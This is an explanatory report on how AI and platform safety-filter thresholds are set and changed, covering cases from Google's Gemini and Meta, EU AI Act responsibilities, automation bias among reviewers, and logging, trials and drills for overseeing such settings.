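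There is a good case for that reasoning. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can take the whole conversation into account, whereas a separate filter adds wrongful blocks like those that frustrated the GDELT Project. Google also kept its fixed safeguards, and a deployer can switch the other filters back on with a few lines of code. But the reason has changed since 2024, when Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick emphasised developers' freedom to choose and said the new models were better at following instructions "while balancing safety". "Inherent safety" is a stronger claim. Google could test it by running harmful prompts with the filters on and off and counting the harmful replies that only the filters stopped, but Google gives no such count in the announcement or on the help page.

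### The same setting on a different filter

Choosing their own level didn't necessarily protect deployers from the change either. In a Google Cloud forum post, *Safety Settings not being applied correctly*, ChrisMICDUP described sending the same message to the old and new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with every filter set to block only content rated "high". The message contained obscenities and a threat to kill. The old version rated it high for harassment and dangerous content, and blocked it. The new version rated it low or negligible in every category and let it through. A reply suggested that the filter had probably changed along with the model.

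Google had announced a new default, but this developer wasn't using the default. When the developer switched to the strictest level, some comments that seemed unsafe still passed. The application also ran Perspective, a separate toxicity classifier, which gave one phrase a 98.8% chance of being toxic, while Gemini once rated the same phrase negligible in every category. A handful of messages can't show how the two filters compare overall, and the results varied from one run to the next. But most deployers don't have a second classifier, so they would have had less chance of noticing.

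Google has also rewritten the definitions of its categories while keeping their names. It once defined hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane", and now defines it as content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes. Its definition of harassment used to cover comments about someone's identity, and now covers abuse, threats and bullying in general. A deployer that set "hate speech" strictly in 2024 to keep swearing out of a children's app could now be filtering something else without having changed its code. Or Google may only have improved its description of a filter that still works the same way. The deployer could find out by sending the filter some mild swearing.

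Google sometimes moves deployers to a new model. On 8 October 2026, it began routing requests for the eight-week-old Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its release notes but didn't mention filters. If the newer model has a different filter, deployers got it without changing their code.

Developers can also suspect a change that never happened, because a technical fault can look like a stricter threshold from outside. In *Safety settings 2025 Update*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people complained that "block none" and "off" had stopped working on an experimental model. One thought that Google was "quietly rewriting the safety thresholds". But a poster who had struggled with the problem all day found that moving to another server fixed it.

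A more recent claim is still unconfirmed. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, alleges that Google tightened the filters in its consumer Gemini app in late August without announcing it. The post relies on user complaints, a fall in the app's ratings and one person's tests. It dates the report of those tests to both 9 August and 9 September, and the second date is a day after the post appeared. Google's release notes list no filter change that month, but they cover the API, not the app.

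### Meta tightens its filters for one population

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta's managers made its automatic filters stricter. Two weeks later, Schechner, Horwitz and a colleague (2023) revealed in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that Meta had made them stricter again for the Palestinian territories alone. The reporters had seen internal documents, including objections from a forum for Muslim employees. Meta had publicly pledged to apply its policies equally around the world, and one employee wrote that its words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

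A December 2023 letter to Meta from Senator Warren's office repeats the Journal's figures. Meta normally hid a comment if its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

These percentages imply a judgment about which errors matter more. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful comment and *W* the cost of wrongly hiding a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that a comment breaks the rules, hiding it is worthwhile when

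*p* × *M* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *W*.

A threshold of *t* therefore makes sense if *M* / *W* = (1 − *t*) / *t*. At 80% the ratio is 0.25, so a wrongly hidden comment counts as four times as bad as a missed one. At 40% the ratio is 1.5, and at 25% it is 3, so a missed comment counts as three times as bad as a wrongly hidden one. Meta may not have reasoned this way, but if the scores were well calibrated, anyone defending the thresholds would have to defend those weights.

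Meta's lower threshold for Palestinian comments may not have lowered the standard of evidence. According to Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson explained the 25% threshold by saying that more of the Palestinian comments broke the rules. If the classifier didn't account for this, its scores for those comments would have been too low. A score of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and a score of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. So if the underlying odds of a violation were twice as high in the Palestinian territories as in the rest of the region, the two thresholds would have required about the same evidence. None of these accounts gives the violation rates needed to check this.

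The lower threshold may also have done more damage there than elsewhere. Schechner and Horwitz reported that Meta's tools handled the Palestinian dialect of Arabic poorly. If a classifier often gives harmless comments middling scores because it handles their dialect poorly, cutting the threshold from 40% to 25% will hide many of them.

### What Meta confirmed, and what nobody measured

Meta confirmed part of this to its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023, Meta had lowered the confidence its violent-content classifier needed to remove posts in any language from Israel and Gaza. In its summary, the Board added that Meta had done the same for other classifiers, including those for hate speech and incitement. The evidence for the separate 25% threshold for Palestinian comments is still the Journal's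 reporting.

The Board's case concerned a video of dead and injured people, some of them children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's system removed the video and automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. After the Board took up the case, Meta accepted that the removal was wrong. However, the case is weak evidence about the effect of the lower threshold, because a video with such a high score might well have been removed before October 7 too.

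Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered online censorship, and cautioned that they weren't necessarily representative. The cases came from more than 60 countries, most of which must lie outside the region where Meta lowered its thresholds, so this total can't isolate the effect of the change either. To measure that effect, someone would have to count the harmless comments in a random sample of those that scored between 25% and 80%, and only Meta could draw that sample.

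Meta did soften the consequences for users, publicly announcing that some automatic removals would not count as strikes, which can lead to account restrictions. It also told the Board that the lower thresholds were temporary, but by 11 December, two months after the attack, it had not restored the old ones. PBS reported that Meta said it would give no further updates on the case because the Board had made no recommendations.

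### Meta loosens its filters in public

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change in the opposite direction. Meta would limit its automatic scanning to illegal content and serious violations, wait for users to report the rest, and require "much higher confidence" before removing anything. He acknowledged that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting large spam attacks. By the end of March, the company had halved its mistakes in the US. It had raised thresholds, switched off automated systems that made too many errors, and sometimes added further checks before removal. It continued to automatically hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers. By the time of Meta's *Integrity Reports,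 Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had cut US mistakes by more than 75%.

Mistakes can fall because a filter removes fewer posts, even if it becomes no more accurate. If it removes half as many posts and the same share of removals is wrong, its mistakes will halve. Meta acknowledged that removals had fallen across a range of policy areas, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018.

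The share of removals that are wrong seems to have changed less than the number of wrong removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision, the share of removals that are correct, at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. So roughly one removal in ten was still a mistake, compared with one or two in ten before the change. These figures are worldwide, while the 75% fall in mistakes is for the US. If the US followed a similar pattern, removals there would have had to fall by about half or more for mistakes to fall that much.

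Meta also expressed the same errors as less than 0.1% of all posted content, which sounds far better than one in ten. Meta measures precision by having people label samples of what it removed, so the figure doesn't measure what it missed. In the invented forum, precision rose even though missed harms tripled.

### Did people see more harmful content?

Prevalence, which measures how much violating content people see, is a better guide to missed harms. In the first quarter after the announcement, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more and has stayed high. The table combines figures from the 2025 reports with those in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

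| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
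| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The rise in early 2025 amounts to roughly 250,000 more views of violent content for every billion views. Meta cited its effort to reduce mistakes as a cause for that quarter and the next. This is unusually direct evidence that loosening safeguards exposed people to more harm, though the thresholds were only one of several things Meta changed at once.

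The later figures are much harder to interpret. Prevalence was about three times as high in mid-2026 as at the end of 2024, but Meta changed how its reviewers label the samples in between, which may account for some of the rise. Meta also planned to start using AI tools to measure prevalence, which could shift the figures again. SMEX, a digital rights group, points out that Meta's January changes also affected what counts as a violation, including for hate speech. If Meta stops prohibiting a kind of insult, the measured prevalence of hate speech falls even though people see the same posts.

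Meta could deal with both problems by keeping a random sample of posts from 2024 and having its current reviewers label them under the current rules. If they found violent content in 0.12% of views in that sample, for example, the changes in labelling and rules would explain about two-fifths of the apparent rise from 0.065% to 0.205%.

The 2026 report also describes a bug that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025, for what Meta called "a very brief period". The company disclosed the bug the following March. A person whose post was removed during that period could not have known whether the cause was a bug or a stricter threshold.

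### Why deployers' changes seldom become public

Google and Meta changed filters across whole products while many people were watching, but a deployer usually changes a filter inside one application. The documentation for pyvideotrans, a video translation tool, unusually includes the code that sets all four Gemini harm filters to "block none". Translators have a good reason to do this, because they have to reproduce the threats and insults in the original. But someone watching the translated video is unlikely to have read the documentation, and few commercial products publish their code.

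If a deployer loosened a filter and a user came to harm, the user would see only the harmful reply. The same reply could appear because the deployer turned the filter off, kept the provider's default, or chose a strict setting at which the classifier made a mistake. To prove that the deployer's choice was to blame, an investigator would need to know which setting applied to that reply, then test whether a stricter one would have blocked it. Even the deployer could find this difficult, because developers can send Google different safety settings with every request. A loose setting might apply to a single reply and leave no record unless someone had saved the request. Google began storing requests by default for some new paid projects in October 2026, which may make such investigations easier.

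Meta's 2023 change became public partly because employees could see what the company was doing and objected to it on a company forum. A start-up with five engineers may have nobody who both notices a change and wants to tell a reporter. Journalists and researchers also pay more attention to Meta than to a small company's chatbot. Known cases will therefore overrepresent large providers and platforms, and a lack of news about deployers is poor evidence that they rarely loosen their filters.

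### Readable names and disclosure

Every control in these cases had a name that an ordinary person could understand, such as "hate speech" or "violent and graphic content", but the names didn't determine whether the public learned of a change. Zuckerberg announced the 2025 loosening himself because he wanted credit for it, while the tightening for Palestinians became public because employees objected and reporters saw the documents. Even announcements can leave out the most useful details. Meta's reports on the loosening don't include how far it raised the thresholds, while the reported thresholds for the tightening are public.

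Named concepts inside a model would probably follow the same pattern. A colleague could easily understand and question a log entry showing that someone cut the weight on "threat" from 0.7 to 0.35. But the people the filter protects would learn about the change only if the company told them or somebody leaked the log.

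## Who answers for a lowered threshold, and how can changes be kept visible?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system answers mainly for how it built the system, and the deployer for how it uses the system. A deployer that changes a high-risk system enough can become its provider, with heavier duties. But lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, and most chatbots will never fall under them. A company's own procedures therefore largely determine whether anyone can see that it has loosened a filter.

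### What the AI Act asks of each side

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes two kinds of high-risk system. One is AI that is a regulated product or serves as a safety component of one. The other is AI intended for certain uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The second kind includes tools that rank job applicants. A profanity filter in a game is almost certainly neither kind.

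Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish employment offices whose managers stopped advisers from overruling an algorithm would presumably have failed the authority requirement.

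According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then has to supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A deployer needs much of this information to choose a threshold sensibly, but Article 25 entitles it to that information only once it has become a provider.

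The original provider can remove even that right to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A deployer that ignores this restriction could take on all of a provider's duties without the original provider's help. Terms can also help the deployer. A company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI components on what information and technical access it will get. That agreement would be a good place to require notice before a supplier changes how its filter scores content.

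The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy | In force, in a weaker form than before |
| Ban on AI for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
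| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems would have applied from August 2026, but the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the rules, also softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they only have to take measures to support its development. This will make it harder to fault a deployer for letting someone move its slider without knowing what the slider does.

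The new ban on intimate and child abuse material covers safeguards, and the regulation mentions content filters as one that providers might use. A provider breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, whereas a deployer breaks it only by using AI for the purpose of making the material, for instance by getting around a filter. If a medical publisher loosened its filter to allow anatomical pictures and the system produced a banned image by accident, the publisher would not have broken the ban. A provider that let its customers switch the filter off might be at greater risk of breaking it.

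### Is moving a slider a "substantial modification"?

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the rules. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those rules or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Schnurr gives an example very close to a safety threshold, in which a retailer's HR department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score applicants need to make the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may have changed. Schnurr leaves open whether this change is substantial, and lists "changes to safety thresholds" among the changes that official guidance could address. The European Commission was still preparing that guidance in June 2026.

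As the definition is worded, whether a deployer becomes a provider by changing a cut-off should depend on what the vendor assessed. Suppose the vendor tested shortlist cut-offs from 50 to 80 and described that range in its assessment. A retailer that moves from 70 to 60 remains a deployer, because the vendor foresaw that change. If the retailer finds a way to set the cut-off at 30, it may well become a provider. It is more awkward if the vendor offers every value from 0 to 100 but assessed only the default, because the retailer could then take on a provider's duties by using an ordinary menu.

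Schnurr points out that providers can choose the breadth of the first assessment strategically, because it determines who has to reassess the system later. A broad assessment protects deployers, but it protects the public only if the provider tested the whole range, since no one has to reassess the system after a change within that range. The guidance could address this by treating a setting as foreseen only if the provider had measured its effects.

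A separate rule covers general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies one becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Loosening a filter outside the model changes none of these. Turning up a concept inside the model comes closer to meeting that test, but a deployer would have to change a great deal to meet it.

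Thresholds can also shift without any deployer deciding to change them. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital buys one system that rates patients' risk before surgery and another that monitors them for deterioration afterwards. The second sets a looser alarm threshold for patients the first rated low-risk, so that nurses get fewer false alarms. The first vendor then releases a routine update, which it had planned for in its assessment. Some patients now get different ratings, and therefore different alarm thresholds, although nobody has altered the alarm system. The change may not count as a substantial modification by either vendor, and the hospital may not know about it.

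### Who can do something about automation bias?

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act therefore misallocates responsibility between the two. Psychologists have linked the bias to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The deployer controls most of these factors, while the provider controls the interface and the instructions.

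They also think the Act takes too little account of design. A design that strongly encourages people to accept a system's output doesn't make the system high-risk under the Act. Some providers can even exempt a system in a listed area by judging that it poses no significant risk because it only supports a human decision. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that judgment, but the exemption criteria don't mention it.

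When a deployer makes a filter stricter, its reviewers get a longer queue with more false alarms. When the deployer loosens the filter, nearly every flag the reviewers see may be right. Either change could affect how carefully they check, and the provider may not know about it.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading Article 26 as requiring deployers to tackle the causes they control. They fear that providers will otherwise treat Article 14 as a duty to display a warning. That fear seems justified, because a warning about discrimination in the European Commission's hiring experiment did not detectably change how often people followed the AI. They also want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, which is still possible because most of the standards are unfinished.

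Proving a breach would be difficult. A single bad decision rarely shows that a reviewer was biased, and it may be unclear what the right decision was. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. The person overseeing the system might still consider the result fair, and a court might use a different test. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for evidence such as timestamps showing that someone approved decisions too quickly to have read them.

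Data protection law already applies, and under it a person's approval may not stop a decision from counting as automated. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that companies could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 and still have made an automated decision under data protection law.

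### Should people oversee the settings instead of the items?

If reviewers tire, defer to the machine and miss most errors that depend on knowing the rules, their time may be better used on the settings. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose a system built on that idea, in which software agents do the routine searching and sorting while people set the norms, thresholds and escalation rules and decide whether to release an update.

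In the main example, a hospital assistant drafts a reply to a patient. A separate model scores the draft for safety and estimates the uncertainty of that score. The system also uses a second kind of uncertainty, which is high when few cases of this type have been audited. If either uncertainty reaches its threshold, the system holds the draft and sends the case for checking. Otherwise, it sends drafts that score as safe and blocks the rest.

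When the checks confirm a failure, software groups it with similar ones and prepares a correction, which may include a new threshold. The correction goes out in a numbered batch, with the failures that prompted it and tests showing what else it affects. If the correction causes trouble, the hospital can go back to the previous version. The assistant itself doesn't change, so it needs no retraining.

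A good reason to set a threshold rather than judge each message separately is that the decision can get more care. A moderator may have a few seconds for each post, but a team choosing a threshold can take a week to test several values and argue about the results. No team could do that for each of the thousands of messages a threshold can affect.

But a mistake in a setting repeats until someone notices. If the invented forum's operators took six months to realise that their looser threshold was a mistake, 1,200 more harmful messages would have got through. People who stop reading individual items may also lose the knowledge they need to choose a threshold well.

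Malomgré and Simoens partly accept this. They propose reducing item-by-item review most for low-risk uses, where people would handle only exceptions. For medium-risk uses, people would approve batches of corrections. For high-risk uses, people would sign each batch and still review high-impact cases.

Their tests show that the system runs, but not that it makes people safer. In the hospital demonstration, the system initially held nine of 15 invented cases for review. After two batches of corrections, it held none, allowing nine and blocking six. But these were the same 15 cases that prompted the corrections, so the result doesn't show how the system would treat a new patient. The researchers make no claim of clinical validity and list the cost of human review among the questions for later work.

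### Limits on who can change what

If people make fewer but larger decisions, each one needs more protection. Fixed safeguards protect against the most extreme mistakes because a deployer can't remove them, by accident or on purpose. They can still miss harms, as the fixed-refusal guard for AI agents did. Deployers also can't correct a fixed safeguard that wrongly blocks something, so providers should keep the number of fixed safeguards small.

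Provider approval addresses a different failure, in which the loosest settings reach someone who will misuse them. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all require approval for some options. But a provider checks an applicant once, and the applicant's staff, products and users can change afterwards. To find out how well approval works, a provider would have to compare the harm caused by approved customers with that caused by similar customers who never had to apply.

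A second person's sign-off guards against one employee's error or self-interest. For example, the manager who wants a looser filter may be the one whose performance review depends on complaints. But a second person who sees the proposed number first may be swayed by it, as the Greek teachers were by a colleague's mark. It would be better to show the second person only the test results and ask for a threshold before revealing the proposal. *Oversight is only as strong as the evidence behind it* (Soares, 2026), a post from a company that sells AI workflow software, cites research in which people were less likely to rely too heavily on AI if they formed their own view first. That research was about recommendations from an AI, not a colleague, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

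### Logs, trials and expiry dates

A dated log lets a deployer find out who changed a setting, when and why, and restore the old value. Drug companies must already keep similar logs. Soares explains that US rules require secure, time-stamped audit trails for electronic records, and European rules require companies to review such trails regularly. But a name and a time prove only that someone took part, and are little evidence that the person thought about the decision. In a sample release that Malomgré and Simoens publish, the signature field contains "regression-verified" instead of a person's name.

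The log should also record which version of the model and filter was running, because the same setting can mean something different after an update. Where developers can send different settings with each request, the log should record those settings as well as the defaults. Malomgré and Simoens attach a version number to every decision the system makes, so an investigator can later tell which rules applied to a particular reply.

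Testing a change on labelled examples shows what it will do before it affects anyone. Even a concept model trained to respond better to corrections needs this test, because the training reduces harmful corrections but doesn't eliminate them. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated such a check on a scoring model that worked on a three-dimensional grid. The model gave credit correctly at 783 points and wrongly at 4,927. Before releasing each batch of corrections, the software predicted its effect on the 783 correct points and shrank or rejected any correction that would damage them. After 12 rounds, it had removed all the wrong credit and kept all 783 correct points.

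That is a clean result on a small, artificial problem, and the researchers point out that it guarantees nothing about the space between the grid points. A trial of a filter has the same limitation, because it covers only messages that resemble the labelled ones. The number of examples matters too. Suppose a filter misses none of *n* harmful examples drawn at random. If its true miss rate were *q*, the chance of that happening would be (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

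*q* ≈ 3 / *n*.

So a filter that catches all of 100 harmful examples could still plausibly miss up to 3% of them in use.

Automatic expiry reverses temporary changes that people forget to undo. If Meta had put an expiry date on its temporary thresholds of October 2023, someone would have had to justify keeping them. When a strict emergency setting expires, protection falls, perhaps while the emergency continues, so the log should record in advance which value the filter will return to. Renewal must also require new evidence, or people will renew the setting out of habit.

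### Checking the filter and the reviewers afterwards

Random checks of unflagged items are the only safeguard on this list that reliably reveals harms the filter missed. They exposed the gap in Bluesky's moderation, but when harm is rare, reviewers have to read many items to find it.

A deployer can check a threshold change by reading only the items it newly allows. If the deployer loosens a threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, these are the items that score between those two values. Random checks are still necessary to find harmful items that score below 0.4, which were already allowed before the change.

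All of these checks depend on reviewers noticing problems. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing this with drills in which an organisation deliberately makes an AI's advice worse and watches whether people reject it. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

Their example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the system would insert a small but important medical mistake. If the doctor tried to send that email, the software would block it and point out the mistake. Doctors who kept missing errors might have to take a course, and if many doctors kept missing them, the organisation might redesign the process or stop using the AI.

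Drills could let a planted error reach a patient, make staff anxious about being tricked, and teach people to distrust good advice. Hunter and colleagues would therefore keep drills out of live work in fields such as nuclear command. Their paper also proposes, but doesn't run, a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether one or two drills with feedback reduce over-reliance, and whether they make people too sceptical.

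A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, used planted errors to expose a serious problem. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
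|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table doesn't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have read correctly without the AI's suggestions, so the fall combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice. A 30% error rate is also much higher than most deployers would accept. Still, a hospital that expected its most experienced staff to catch the AI's mistakes would have learned that they missed more than half.

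A drill should include both false alarms and misses. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study of chest X-rays, gave six radiologists 90 results, of which 12 were wrong (eight false alarms and four misses). A moderation team that planted only harmless posts with false flags would not learn whether its reviewers notice threats that the system missed.

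### A charity asks for a looser filter

In an invented example, a medical charity runs an advice chatbot for people who self-harm and for the nurses who support them. A filter scores each draft reply from 0 to 1 and blocks those scoring 0.4 or higher. Nurses complain that it keeps blocking advice on dressing wounds, and the chatbot's manager asks to raise the threshold to 0.7.

The charity first checks its legal position. A chatbot that gives general advice is probably not high-risk. It might become high-risk if the charity used it to decide who gets an urgent appointment, because the high-risk areas listed in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* include access to essential services. The provider blocks replies that encourage suicide, whatever the threshold. It allows any setting up to 0.8 without approval, so nobody outside the charity will look at the request.

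The charity then tries three thresholds on 600 past drafts about self-harm that its clinicians have labelled.

| Blocks from | Harmless replies blocked, of 400 | Dangerous replies passed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (current) | 120 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.7 (requested) | 20 | 30 |

A threshold of 0.7 would eliminate nearly all the wrongful blocks but let through five times as many dangerous replies. Staff read the 24 extra replies and find that 19 state how much of a common medicine causes serious harm. A nurse may need this information, but a person in crisis could use it to hurt themselves. Because the text is the same in both cases, no threshold can allow it for the nurse and block it for the person in crisis.

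The charity's clinical lead sees these results before the manager's request and chooses 0.5 for the public and 0.7 for nurses who log in. The manager agrees. The log records both names, the old and new values, the reason, the trial results and the version of the filter. Both settings will return to 0.4 after 90 days unless someone justifies them again. On its safety page, the charity tells users that the filter now lets through more replies about injuries and medicines, and explains how to report a bad one.

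Suppose the chatbot drafts 100 dangerous replies to the public each month. Based on the trial, about five will probably now get through the filter, up from three. If the filter passes 19,000 public replies in all, a counsellor reading them at random would have to read about 3,800 to find a dangerous one. But only 150 of them score between 0.4 and 0.5, and those should include the two extra dangerous replies, so she reads all 150 every month.

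To test the counsellor, a colleague mixes 20 replies that the clinicians know to be dangerous into the 450 she reads over the three months. Users never receive the planted replies, which removes the main danger of a drill. Planting one reply in a thousand would have been far too few, because she would probably never have seen one. She spots 15 of the 20, or 75%, but with so few examples her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. If she also found six real dangerous replies, the best estimate of how many there actually were is 6 / 0.75, or eight.

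Shortly before the 90 days are up, the provider releases a new model with a new filter. The charity runs its 600 labelled replies again and finds that a threshold of 0.5 now passes 22 of the 200 dangerous ones, more than twice as many as before, although nobody at the charity changed the setting. The charity returns the public threshold to 0.4 and asks the provider what changed. The chatbot isn't high-risk, so Article 25 doesn't oblige the provider to explain, and the charity can insist on an answer only if its contract gives it that right.
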